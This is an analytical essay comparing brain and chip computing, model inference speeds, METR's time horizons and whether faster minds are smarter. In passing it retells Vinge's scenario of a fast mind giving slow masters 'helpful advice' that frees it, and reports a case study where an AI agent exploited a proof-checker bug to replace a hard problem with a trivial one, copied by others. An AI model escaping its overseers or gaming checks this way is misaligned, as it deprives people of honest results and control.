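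The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* gives more reason for caution. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. With so few neurons, lack of computing power can hardly have been the main obstacle. Researchers did not know enough about what the cells and connections do. Carlsmith's 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is what a computer would need if fairly simple models of neurons are good enough, which nobody has confirmed even for a very small nervous system.

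### One brain and one chip

If the estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is right, a single chip can already do as much arithmetic as a brain. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, compares chips to Nvidia's H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The database lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. Google's newer TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many. Eight-bit numbers are imprecise, but AI companies now commonly use them to train and run models.

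The other resources look very different:

| | Human brain | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (operations per second) | 10¹⁵ (range 10¹³–10¹⁷) | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Storage (terabytes) | 1,600–10,000 | 0.08 |
| Memory traffic (terabytes per second) | 10–1,000 | 3.35 |
| Power (watts) | 20 | 700 |

The storage figures for the brain come from two attempts to record its wiring. The lower figure follows a 2007 scheme, cited by Carlsmith, that uses 16 bytes for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. One byte records the synapse's state, and the other 15 identify the synapse and the two neurons it joins. The higher figure, 10,000 terabytes, is what the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed to store the synaptic strengths in a simulation of the brain. He didn't have that much storage, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

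An H100 holds 80 gigabytes in its fast memory, so storing the smaller version would take 20,000 of them and storing the larger would take 125,000. The gap in memory traffic is smaller. If each spike reaching a synapse requires fetching one byte, the brain's 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second amount to 10 to 1,000 terabytes per second, which would take between 3 and 300 chips to read. A brain avoids most of this traffic because its synapses store information where they use it.

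These numbers matter more for copying a brain than for building an AI of another design, which might do the same tasks with far fewer stored values. But memory limits ordinary AI systems as well. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates how many requests the world's AI chips could serve at once when they run AI agents. This capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while peak arithmetic grew only 2.6 times. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the measure accounts for the size and speed of memory and the links between chips. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, a much bigger lead than it has in arithmetic. Even this measure overstates performance, since the GB300 managed about half of what the formula predicted in a test with a real model.

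### Energy per operation

Dividing power by operations per second gives the energy used per operation. For the brain, at Carlsmith's central figure, this is 20 ÷ 10¹⁵, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. For the H100 it is 700 ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵), or 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 18 times as much. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e draws 380 watts and does 93% as many operations per second as an H100, so it uses about ten times as much energy per operation as the brain. A data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips alone, so the difference is larger when the whole data centre is counted.

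| | Joules per operation |
|---|---|
| Brain, if it needs 10¹³ FLOP/s | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| H100 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| TPU v6e | 2.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Brain, if it needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Brain, if it needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Landauer limit, one operation in today's multiplier circuits | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Landauer limit, one erased bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |

How efficient the brain is compared with a computer depends on how many FLOP/s it is estimated to perform. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the brain is about 1,800 times as efficient as an H100, while at the bottom the H100 is about six times as efficient as the brain. At the central figure, the brain is more efficient, but by less than people often claim.

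The brain and the H100 both use far more energy than physics requires. Per operation, the brain uses about seven million times the Landauer limit for one bit, and the H100 uses more than 100 million times that limit. These ratios exaggerate the waste, because an operation in a real circuit erases many bits. Compared with the limit for today's multiplier circuits, the brain still uses 10,000 times as much energy and the H100 about 180,000 times as much. Machines could therefore in principle become more efficient than the brain, although the Landauer limit provides no guidance on how to build a better chip.

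### All the chips and all the brains

Epoch AI estimated the world's total AI computing capacity at 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. At peak speed, these would perform about 4 × 10²² operations per second. Eight billion human brains would perform 8 × 10²⁴ if each performs 10¹⁵. By this estimate, the world's AI chips have about half a percent of the computing capacity of all human brains, equivalent to about 40 million brains.

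The uncertainty about the brain makes this comparison uncertain too. The same chips match four billion people if a brain needs 10¹³ FLOP/s, but only 400,000 if it needs 10¹⁷. The chip total is more certain, but it somewhat overstates the computing available because it uses peak speeds and includes chips not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running.

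Measured against all human brains combined, AI comes much closer in energy use than in computing. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, citing Stanford University's AI Index 2026, reports that AI data centres were using about 29.6 gigawatts by late 2025, including 11.8 gigawatts in the chips. Those brains run on about 160 gigawatts.

AI chips are catching up quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) forecasts about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. If each is as powerful as an H100, together they would do about 5% of the arithmetic of all human brains. Growth of 2.5 times a year would close the gap in the early 2030s. But at the H100's energy per operation,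 the 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second needed to match all human brains would take about 2,800 gigawatts for the chips alone, about 240 times what AI chips drew in late 2025. Growth on that scale needs far more efficient chips, far more electricity, or both.

For a single mind, total computing power matters less than how much one developer can put in one place. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100 chips, or about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second. Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10% chance that matching a brain would take that much. A lack of computing power is therefore unlikely to be what stops the largest developers from building a machine that can do what one brain does.

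### Running a mind and finding one

Moravec and Kurzweil used their estimates to forecast when machines would reach human ability, by working out when affordable hardware would match the brain. Both knew that a machine would also need the right program. The H100 shows how much the program matters. When it went on sale in 2022, the chip could already do as much arithmetic as a brain on Carlsmith's central estimate, but the models it could run improved greatly over the following years. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Better chips account for part of this, but better models must account for much of the rest.

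Carlsmith's figure is for the computation needed to run such a program once someone has it. Developers today find their programs by training, which means running a network a huge number of times and adjusting it along the way. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

Language models take far more computation to train. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single H100 running at full speed would need about 8,000 years to do that much arithmetic, even though it does twice as much per second as Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain.

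At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a person's brain performs only about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years, a five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. The brain may have a better way of learning, or evolution may have done much of the learning before birth, but we can't tell which from a count of operations per second.

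## Do today's AI systems think and work faster than people?

A chip that performs as many operations per second as the brain may still think more slowly or much faster, because speed also depends on how many operations can't start until others finish. Ege Erdil estimated this delay for language models in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). His example was Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor that runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second.

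Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, in which the chip combines the input with a large grid of parameters, the stored numbers that training adjusts. The chip must first fetch these numbers, which takes about 30 cycles from the nearest cache (a small memory beside the arithmetic units) and 200 to 350 from the next one. Starting each operation adds more delay. Even the smallest matrix multiplication therefore takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, and one large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy takes at least 100 microseconds.

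A typical model had about 100 layers with at least two multiplications each, and every layer needs the result of the one before:

100 µs × 200 = 20 ms per token, or 50 tokens per second

The chip completes about 28 million cycles in those 20 milliseconds, so its clock rate is a poor measure of how fast the model thinks.

Erdil went further and concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He pointed out that a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has enough computing power to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. But this calculation compares throughput and ignores the fact that the model's 200 multiplications have to happen in sequence. At Bostrom's rate of about a hundred steps per second, a brain would need two seconds for them, a hundred times as long as the A100 needs. Erdil's calculation is a good argument against comparing clock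 rates, but it gives little support to his wider conclusion.

### Why a fast token costs more

Erdil soon replaced the rough figure of 50 with a fuller model. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates how fast a company can run a language model at a given price. In the simplest case the whole model fits on one chip. For every token, the chip reads all the parameters from its main memory and does two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. It can read and calculate simultaneously, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

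time per token = max(pN ÷ B, 2Nb ÷ C)

N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, and B is the memory bandwidth, or how many bytes the chip can read per second. C is the number of operations the chip can do per second, and b is the number of requests it handles together.

Meta's small model Llama 3 8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters of two bytes each. An H100 needs 4.8 milliseconds to read these 16 gigabytes, but only about 16 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one request. Once the chip has read a parameter, it can use it for many requests, so it can serve about 300 people in the same pass. Each of them gets about 210 tokens per second, the same as a lone user would, while the chip's total output rises from 210 to more than 60,000 tokens per second. Beyond about 300 users, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading and everyone waits longer.

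Splitting the model across several chips does speed up a single answer, because each chip has less to read. The drawback is that each chip then computes only part of every result. The chips have to exchange their parts and add them up, about four times per layer, and this takes longer the more chips there are. For n chips, L layers and a delay t of about a microsecond for a message between neighbouring chips, Erdil's formula becomes

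time per token ≈ 8Lt(√n − 1) + pN ÷ (nB)

The first term grows with n and the second shrinks. Past a certain number of chips, adding more makes the model slower, no matter how much a company is willing to spend. Erdil calculated that number and the resulting speed for several well-known models on H100 chips. The figures for GPT-4 rely on an unofficial description of its design.

| Model | Best number of chips | Tokens per second at most |
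|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 173 | 56 |
| PaLM-540B | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |

Companies get less than this in practice. In 2024, the fastest service running on Nvidia chips generated about 400 tokens per second with Llama 3 8B and 150 with Llama 3 70B.

With the best number of chips, the time per token for a large model is roughly

3 × (4Lt)^(2/3) × (pN ÷ B)^(1/3)

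Faster memory helps little because, as the last factor shows, time falls only with the cube root of bandwidth. Halving the time requires memory eight times as fast. Model size matters more because it enters the formula twice, through the number of parameters and the number of layers. The parameters contribute a factor of N^(1/3). Larger models also tend to have more layers, with L growing roughly as N^(1/4), so the layers contribute a factor of N^(1/6). Multiplied together, these give N^(1/2), so a model four times as large takes about twice as long per token. Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, took 4 milliseconds per token at best. From that, the rule predicts 11 milliseconds for the 62-billion-parameter model and 33 for the 540-billion one. The measured times were 13 and 32.

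Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a shorter account of the same work, identifies the fixed delay in each exchange as a critical bottleneck. One common method of adding up results across the eight chips in a server takes 30 microseconds even when the result is a single byte. Without such delays, a company could quadruple a model's speed each time it doubled its spending per token. In practice, doubling the spending yields a smaller speedup. Companies increase speed by letting fewer people share each pass, which reduces the data exchanged but leaves each user paying for more of the hardware. Speculative decoding, by contrast, can double the speed at no extra cost because one reading of the parameters then serves several tokens.

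### Speeds in 2026

Today's models write about 50 to more than 1,000 tokens per second. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produces 52.8, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and has a fast mode that is about 2.5 times as fast. Some smaller models are much faster. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which reproduces June measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis, lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 358. The fastest model on the list, at 1,075, is Mercury 2, a diffusion model from the start-up Inception that refines many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one.

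Special hardware can speed up an ordinary model just as much. Cerebras makes very large chips that keep a model's parameters beside the arithmetic units. In a 2025 demonstration, its hardware ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 1,500 tokens per second, more than six times Erdil's maximum for a model of this size on H100s.

A common rule of thumb for English is three-quarters of a word per token. The table compares these speeds, converted to words at that rate, with those of a fast typist, an audiobook narrator and an ordinary reader.

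| | Words per second |
|---|---|
| Typing (120 words per minute) | 2 |
| Narrating (160 words per minute) | 2.7 |
| Reading silently (about 240 words per minute) | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 170 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 270 |
| Mercury 2 | 810 |
| Llama 70B on Cerebras | 1,100 |

Claude Opus 5 writes about 20 times as fast as the typist and 10 times as fast as most people read. It produces about 200 bits per second, by the same count that gave the typist 10. In the discussion below his 2024 post, Erdil used a more cautious conversion of 50 tokens to about 20 words, which would roughly halve all the model figures. The typist is only copying, and someone who has to think of what to write is much slower.

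A lead of 20 to 500 times matters a great deal, but it is far smaller than the ten-million-fold difference in switching rates. It is also smaller than the 10,000-fold lead that Yudkowsky and Soares consider physically possible. To write 10,000 times as fast as the typist, a model would need to produce about 27,000 tokens per second.

Models have a bigger speed advantage over people in reading than in writing. All the words of a document exist before the model starts, so it can process thousands of them in parallel, but it has to write its own words one after another.

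### How much faster could a model run?

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks current speeds are far from the limit. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, he lists ten ways to speed up the Cerebras demonstration, which finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. Engineers could design a programming language that needs fewer tokens, compress the model's written reasoning into a few forward passes, or merge several layers into one. They could also build a chip with one model wired into it and run it at a much higher clock rate, submerged in coolant. Gwern would not be surprised if all these changes together made the task 150 times faster, cutting it to about 10 milliseconds, the time a virtual-reality headset takes to draw a new picture.

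He admits that hardly anyone needs a program that quickly. He is concerned about contests, where a fast and fairly stupid system can beat a slower and cleverer one. A trading firm that is a nanosecond ahead may win most trades. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors by waiting to see which shape its opponent is forming.

In the discussion under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips estimated that a machine with a separate multiplier for every connection in the network could run one to two million times as fast as a brain. Someone replied that signals could not cross such a machine fast enough, because 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes more than three microseconds to travel a kilometre, so the parts could act in step at most 300,000 times per second. The engineer answered that the parts need not all act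 in step, because each group of chips could handle one layer and pass the result on. Even with that limit, the machine would take 300 times as many steps per second as the engineer assumed for a brain.

The speed of light is a much weaker constraint on a compact machine. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers, so it needs about 320 exchanges between chips for each token. At 30 microseconds each, these exchanges take almost 10 milliseconds, but light could cross a one-metre machine 320 times in about one microsecond. The delays that hold back today's systems come mostly from how their chips communicate, which engineers can work on.

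Quality is a more serious problem for Gwern's estimate. Several of his proposals make the model smaller or simpler, and Erdil notes that anyone can get a faster model by accepting a worse one. For instance, GPT-3.5 took less time per token than GPT-4. Gwern proposes running ten fast copies and having another choose the best answer, which should work for programs that a computer can test, but less well for a legal opinion. To reach 10 milliseconds, he also assumes that the savings from many untried changes can simply be multiplied together. Some of those changes shorten the answer, which finishes the task sooner but doesn't speed up the thinking.

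### From tokens to finished work

Tokens per second became a worse measure of speed once models began to reason at length. According to Epoch AI, developers used to consider 10 tokens per second fast enough because users could not read any faster. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens that the user never sees. If it writes 10,000 at 50 per second before starting a 200-word answer, the user waits more than three minutes for the answer to begin. A fast typist who already knew the answer would type it in less time than that.

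A model can also finish a task sooner by producing fewer tokens, even if it produces them no faster. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than its predecessor on OpenAI's test of professional work while producing 22% fewer tokens. At the same token rate, it would finish in 78% of the time. People have no equivalent measure, because nobody knows how many "tokens" a person uses while thinking.

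The time needed for a whole task avoids these difficulties. In mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* listed GPT-6 Luna, on its low reasoning setting, as the quickest model, with an average of 0.6 minutes per task across tests that include programming, office work and scientific problems. The calculation divides all the tokens a model writes by its overall speed, so it includes hidden reasoning but not the time other software takes to run. There are no human times for comparison.

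METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, has observed both people and AI agents (models that use tools and work through a task in many steps). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes agents as typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. Much of the gain comes from taking fewer steps, because agents often write a program in one go and have less to look up. METR gives no exact times because they vary so much with the company running the model and the tools the model has. The overall gain is still far smaller than the 20-fold lead in writing speed. Agents have to wait for programs to run, and they may spend much of their output on reasoning that a skilled person can skip.

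The advantage can disappear on harder work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% they cut from the training time. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The best two improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, and above a budget of $3,300, no model was better value than a person. These results measure cost rather than hours, and the best models are now a generation newer. But an agent that quickly tries ideas that fail may take longer to make progress than a person who works more slowly on better ideas.

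Machines that become as good as people at a task do not automatically become faster at it, and chess programs are an older example. In 1997, a program on an ordinary computer needed far more time than the best humans to play as well as they did. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play at that level within the time limit.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR is best known for its time horizon, which is given in hours but does not measure speed. A horizon of 20 hours would not mean that a model works for 20 hours, or that it does 20 hours' work in some shorter time. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that models were also getting harder to measure.

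*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the human completion time at which a model's chance of success on a task falls to 50%. To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has each model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. If engineers made an agent with a 20-hour horizon run ten times faster without changing its answers, the horizon would still be 20 hours.

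The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, using the time they take people as the scale. Each task must be a connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Success also depends on factors other than a task's length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

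The horizon estimates are also very imprecise. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons vary enormously with the kind of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

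METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to check, which suits AI models. The people it times also start each task with little background knowledge, so they probably take longer than someone who does that work every day. The November update added tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful.

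Agents do less well in AI companies' own research than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this kind to argue that METR's chart badly overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do. He is right about the gap, though OpenAI's success rates have risen quickly, from 23% and 13% in March. Agents may do even worse for other employers. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six models, including the two strongest, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

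Agents still save time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers can now test experimental tools in a day instead of several. But the agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. Suppose an agent spends half an hour on a task that would take a person three hours, and the person needs another half hour to check the result. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the person redoes the failures from scratch, the task takes 2 hours and 37 minutes on average. The agent works six times as fast as the person but saves an average of 23 minutes per task.

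## Would a faster mind be a more intelligent one?

An AI agent that fails half of its tasks would still fail half if it ran a hundred times faster, unless it used the time saved to do better. People have long disputed whether speed can make up for a lack of ability, and the best-known argument uses a dog as its example.

### The fast-thinking dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. He used the example to distinguish two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs fast, much like Bostrom's speed superintelligence, while "strong superhumanity" also thinks in a better way.

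Vinge thought the weak kind could still be dangerous. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within what felt like a few years to the prisoner, the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would also set them free. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh turned the dog into an objection. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) writes that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. His argument runs roughly as follows:

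1. Running a mind faster changes how soon it reaches a result, but not which results it can reach.
2. A dog could not learn chess in any amount of time.
3. A faster dog therefore could not learn it either, so speed alone does not produce intelligence.

Walsh accepts that faster computers help AI researchers, and in 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. But he objects to inferring intelligence from clock speed. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

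The argument works for dogs, but its first premise holds only for a mind whose abilities stay roughly fixed. A person who can't play chess today can learn the rules in an afternoon and study openings for ten years. Someone who can't multiply large numbers in their head can use pencil and paper, or build a calculator. People use time to learn, search through more possibilities and make tools, all of which extend what they can do next. A human-level mind running a thousand times faster could fit ten years of study into four days.

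*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) answers Walsh similarly, pointing out that an emulated human brain would start with human abilities. It adds that an AI might have more powerful mental representations than people do, though that would be an advantage in quality, not speed.

This reply is strong, but it does not show how far extra time would take a human-level mind. Many people play chess for forty years without becoming masters. Walsh notes that human intelligence depends on long experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace. We have no record of one person working on a problem for a thousand years. Science has made progress over such periods, but new people kept joining and disagreeing with their predecessors.

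Genewein and colleagues argue that if millions or billions of human-level systems each ran orders of magnitude faster than a person, it would be hard to deny that the group was superintelligent, even though no single system was cleverer than a human. Under their definition, a superintelligence should need only about a year to do what ten thousand experts do in ten years, which is 100,000 years of work. One human-level mind would have to run 100,000 times faster than a person to do that much in a year. At 500 times human speed, close to the largest lead in writing speed that today's models have, it would take 200 copies, and they would have to divide the work without loss.

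### What a million-fold speed-up buys

The value of extra speed depends on how quickly a problem grows. Suppose a safe has a row of switches, and only one setting of all the switches opens it. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. If one machine can try every setting of 40 switches in an hour, a machine a million times faster can manage only 60 switches in about the same time, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. In general, for a search that tries everything:

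extra steps = log(speed-up) ÷ log(options per step)

For yes-or-no choices, a million-fold speed-up adds log 10⁶ ÷ log 2, or about 20 steps of lookahead. A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position, so the same speed-up adds log 10⁶ ÷ log 35, or about 3.9 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player). That is about two more moves for each side. A further million-fold speed-up would add only two more.

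Chess programs do much better than this because they don't try everything. A method called alpha-beta pruning abandons a line of play as soon as it finds a reply that makes the line pointless. At best, this has the same effect as reducing the 35 options to about six. Judgement about which moves look promising can reduce them further, and every reduction makes speed more valuable:

| Moves considered at each turn | Half-moves gained from a million-fold speed-up |
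|---|---|
| 35 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 19.9 |

Good judgement also helps far more than speed. Looking 12 half-moves ahead with 35 options at each turn means examining about 3 × 10¹⁸ lines of play, but with three options it means examining only 531,441. A program that can select the three most promising moves at each turn can therefore search as far ahead as an exhaustive program that runs six trillion times faster, although it may exclude the best move.

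Genewein and colleagues draw the same lesson from the history of AI. They write that giving brute-force search more computing power fails on almost every realistic problem, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently. This supports Walsh, since a dog that thought faster still couldn't play chess. But it also shows why his conclusion doesn't apply to a mind with good judgement, which gains much more from each increase in speed.

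Some work has no such explosion of possibilities, so a machine that reads a million times faster can get through a million times as many contracts. At the other extreme, Walsh points out that some problems grow so quickly that even exponential improvements in computing can't keep up, and that no algorithm can solve certain others. He accepts that shortcuts often work well in practice but expects them to have limits too.

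Those limits are hard to locate. Genewein and colleagues explain that most results in complexity theory concern exact answers or the worst possible case. For example, no machine is likely to play provably perfect chess, but very strong play takes far less computing. For many problems, the only way to learn whether a good shortcut exists may be to find one and run it. We can therefore infer little from complexity theory about what a superintelligence could do in practice.

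### A measure of intelligence without a clock

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a general measure of intelligence. It is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer program could produce, with simpler tasks counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is a task, meaning a world to act in and a rule for giving rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the task. A task whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. A specialist such as AlphaGo scores low because Go is one task among infinitely many.

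The formula has no term for time. The agent and the world take turns, and the agent can take as long as it needs for each move. Running the same agent a million times faster therefore doesn't change its score, as Walsh's first premise would suggest. Extra speed raises the score only if the agent uses it to do more computing before each move and chooses better as a result. This makes the measure a poor guide to usefulness in an emergency, where a correct diagnosis may come too late, but it clearly separates speed from intelligence.

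Hutter also described AIXI, the agent that would get the highest possible score. It starts with every computable hypothesis about how its world works and gives simple hypotheses more weight. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it. It then picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward, taking all the hypotheses into account. It explores when more information is expected to be useful and stops exploring once it has enough.

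No computer can run AIXI, which would have to weigh infinitely many programs, many of which never finish. Researchers have written programs that approximate it, and these are guaranteed to improve with more computing. In theory, then, enough computing power can produce any level of intelligence short of AIXI's. But Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to keep improving steadily. As with the switches on the safe, each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs, so a machine a million times faster can consider programs only about 20 bits longer, the length of two and a half typed characters.

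More efficient approximations exist, though none is yet practical for large problems. Critics also question whether an average over all computable worlds is the right standard for a machine that has to work in this one. Even so, the theory partly supports both sides of the dog argument, since more computing can always help the right algorithm but helps very little without good shortcuts.

### More time and more attempts

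Language models offer a practical test, because a user can give the same model more time, either to reason longer before it answers or to make many attempts and submit the best.

Both methods help, but the gains are limited. Genewein and colleagues judge that the performance of today's models levels off fairly quickly as they get more computing power when they are used, so this alone would not turn a human-level system into a superintelligence. A better model may also need less time. GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor while writing fewer tokens, so its improvement can't have come from thinking for longer.

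Simple probability shows what repeated attempts can achieve. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A weak model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. It would need about 90 attempts to match a stronger model that succeeds 60% of the time on its first attempt. If the weak model's success rate is zero, no number of attempts will help.

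Real tasks vary in how reliably a model can solve them. GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the tasks it sometimes solved, a single attempt would solve about half of all the tasks. Unlimited attempts would raise this to about two-thirds, with further gains only if some of the tasks it "never" solved were very hard for it rather than impossible. In METR's NanoGPT test, too, the models made only small improvements with large budgets.

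Repeated attempts help a model least when it lacks the relevant ideas. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford tested an extreme case in *Introducing talkie* (2026). They trained pairs of language models with the same design, one on text from before 1931 and the other on the modern web, and tested both on Python programming problems. Each model saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem, but the models trained on old text still did far worse. They solved only problems that needed a single simple line, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. Larger models trained on old text did better, but the improvement with size was slow.

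Someone or something also has to recognise the successful attempt. A computer can test a program or check a proof, but picking the best of a hundred business plans may be as hard as writing one. If the check is flawed, making more attempts also makes it more likely that one will exploit the flaw. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. When the agents struggled, one of them discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Others soon copied the trick, although several agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.

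### The abstraction barrier

A search also needs a set of options to search through. A chess program chooses among moves that the rules define, and a language model works with concepts that people developed. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suspects that for this reason AI systems that learn mainly from human writing may be unable to go beyond human concepts. The report calls this limit the abstraction barrier. If it exists, these systems would be superhuman only in speed and memory.

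Lerchner holds that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because an agent with experience must first connect the physical world to the symbols that a computer manipulates. People made that connection for concepts such as force and causality, and models inherited the results. The report allows that large groups of AI systems might become superintelligent even if the barrier kept each one near human level.

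Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They consider it highly improbable that the model could work its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but no person alive before Newton could have done it either. As they acknowledge, people took millennia to reach today's understanding and had telescopes and laboratories along the way. A model limited to old books would lack the measurements as well as the concepts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a fairer test, in which an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s would try to come up with general relativity. In the version that Levine and colleagues cite, the model's knowledge stops in 1911, four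 years before Einstein finished the theory.

Tom Zahavy, also of Google DeepMind, expects a language model to fail such a test. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises his argument that models can draw conclusions from rules, find patterns in data and choose the most likely of several known explanations, but cannot invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. Zahavy thinks a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but not come up with those assumptions.

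Zahavy argues that models learn by correcting errors, and Newton's physics had hardly any. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet called Vulcan. A system that only tried to reduce its errors would have added the planet too. Einstein instead imagined how it would feel to fall freely, and Zahavy concludes that such leaps require a body or something that simulates one.

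Zahavy's argument describes training better than it describes what a trained model can do. A user can ask a model to look for conflicts between theories as well as errors in data. Physicists faced such a conflict in 1911, because Newton's gravity acts instantly while special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. Zahavy could still be right that no model would resolve the conflict as Einstein did.

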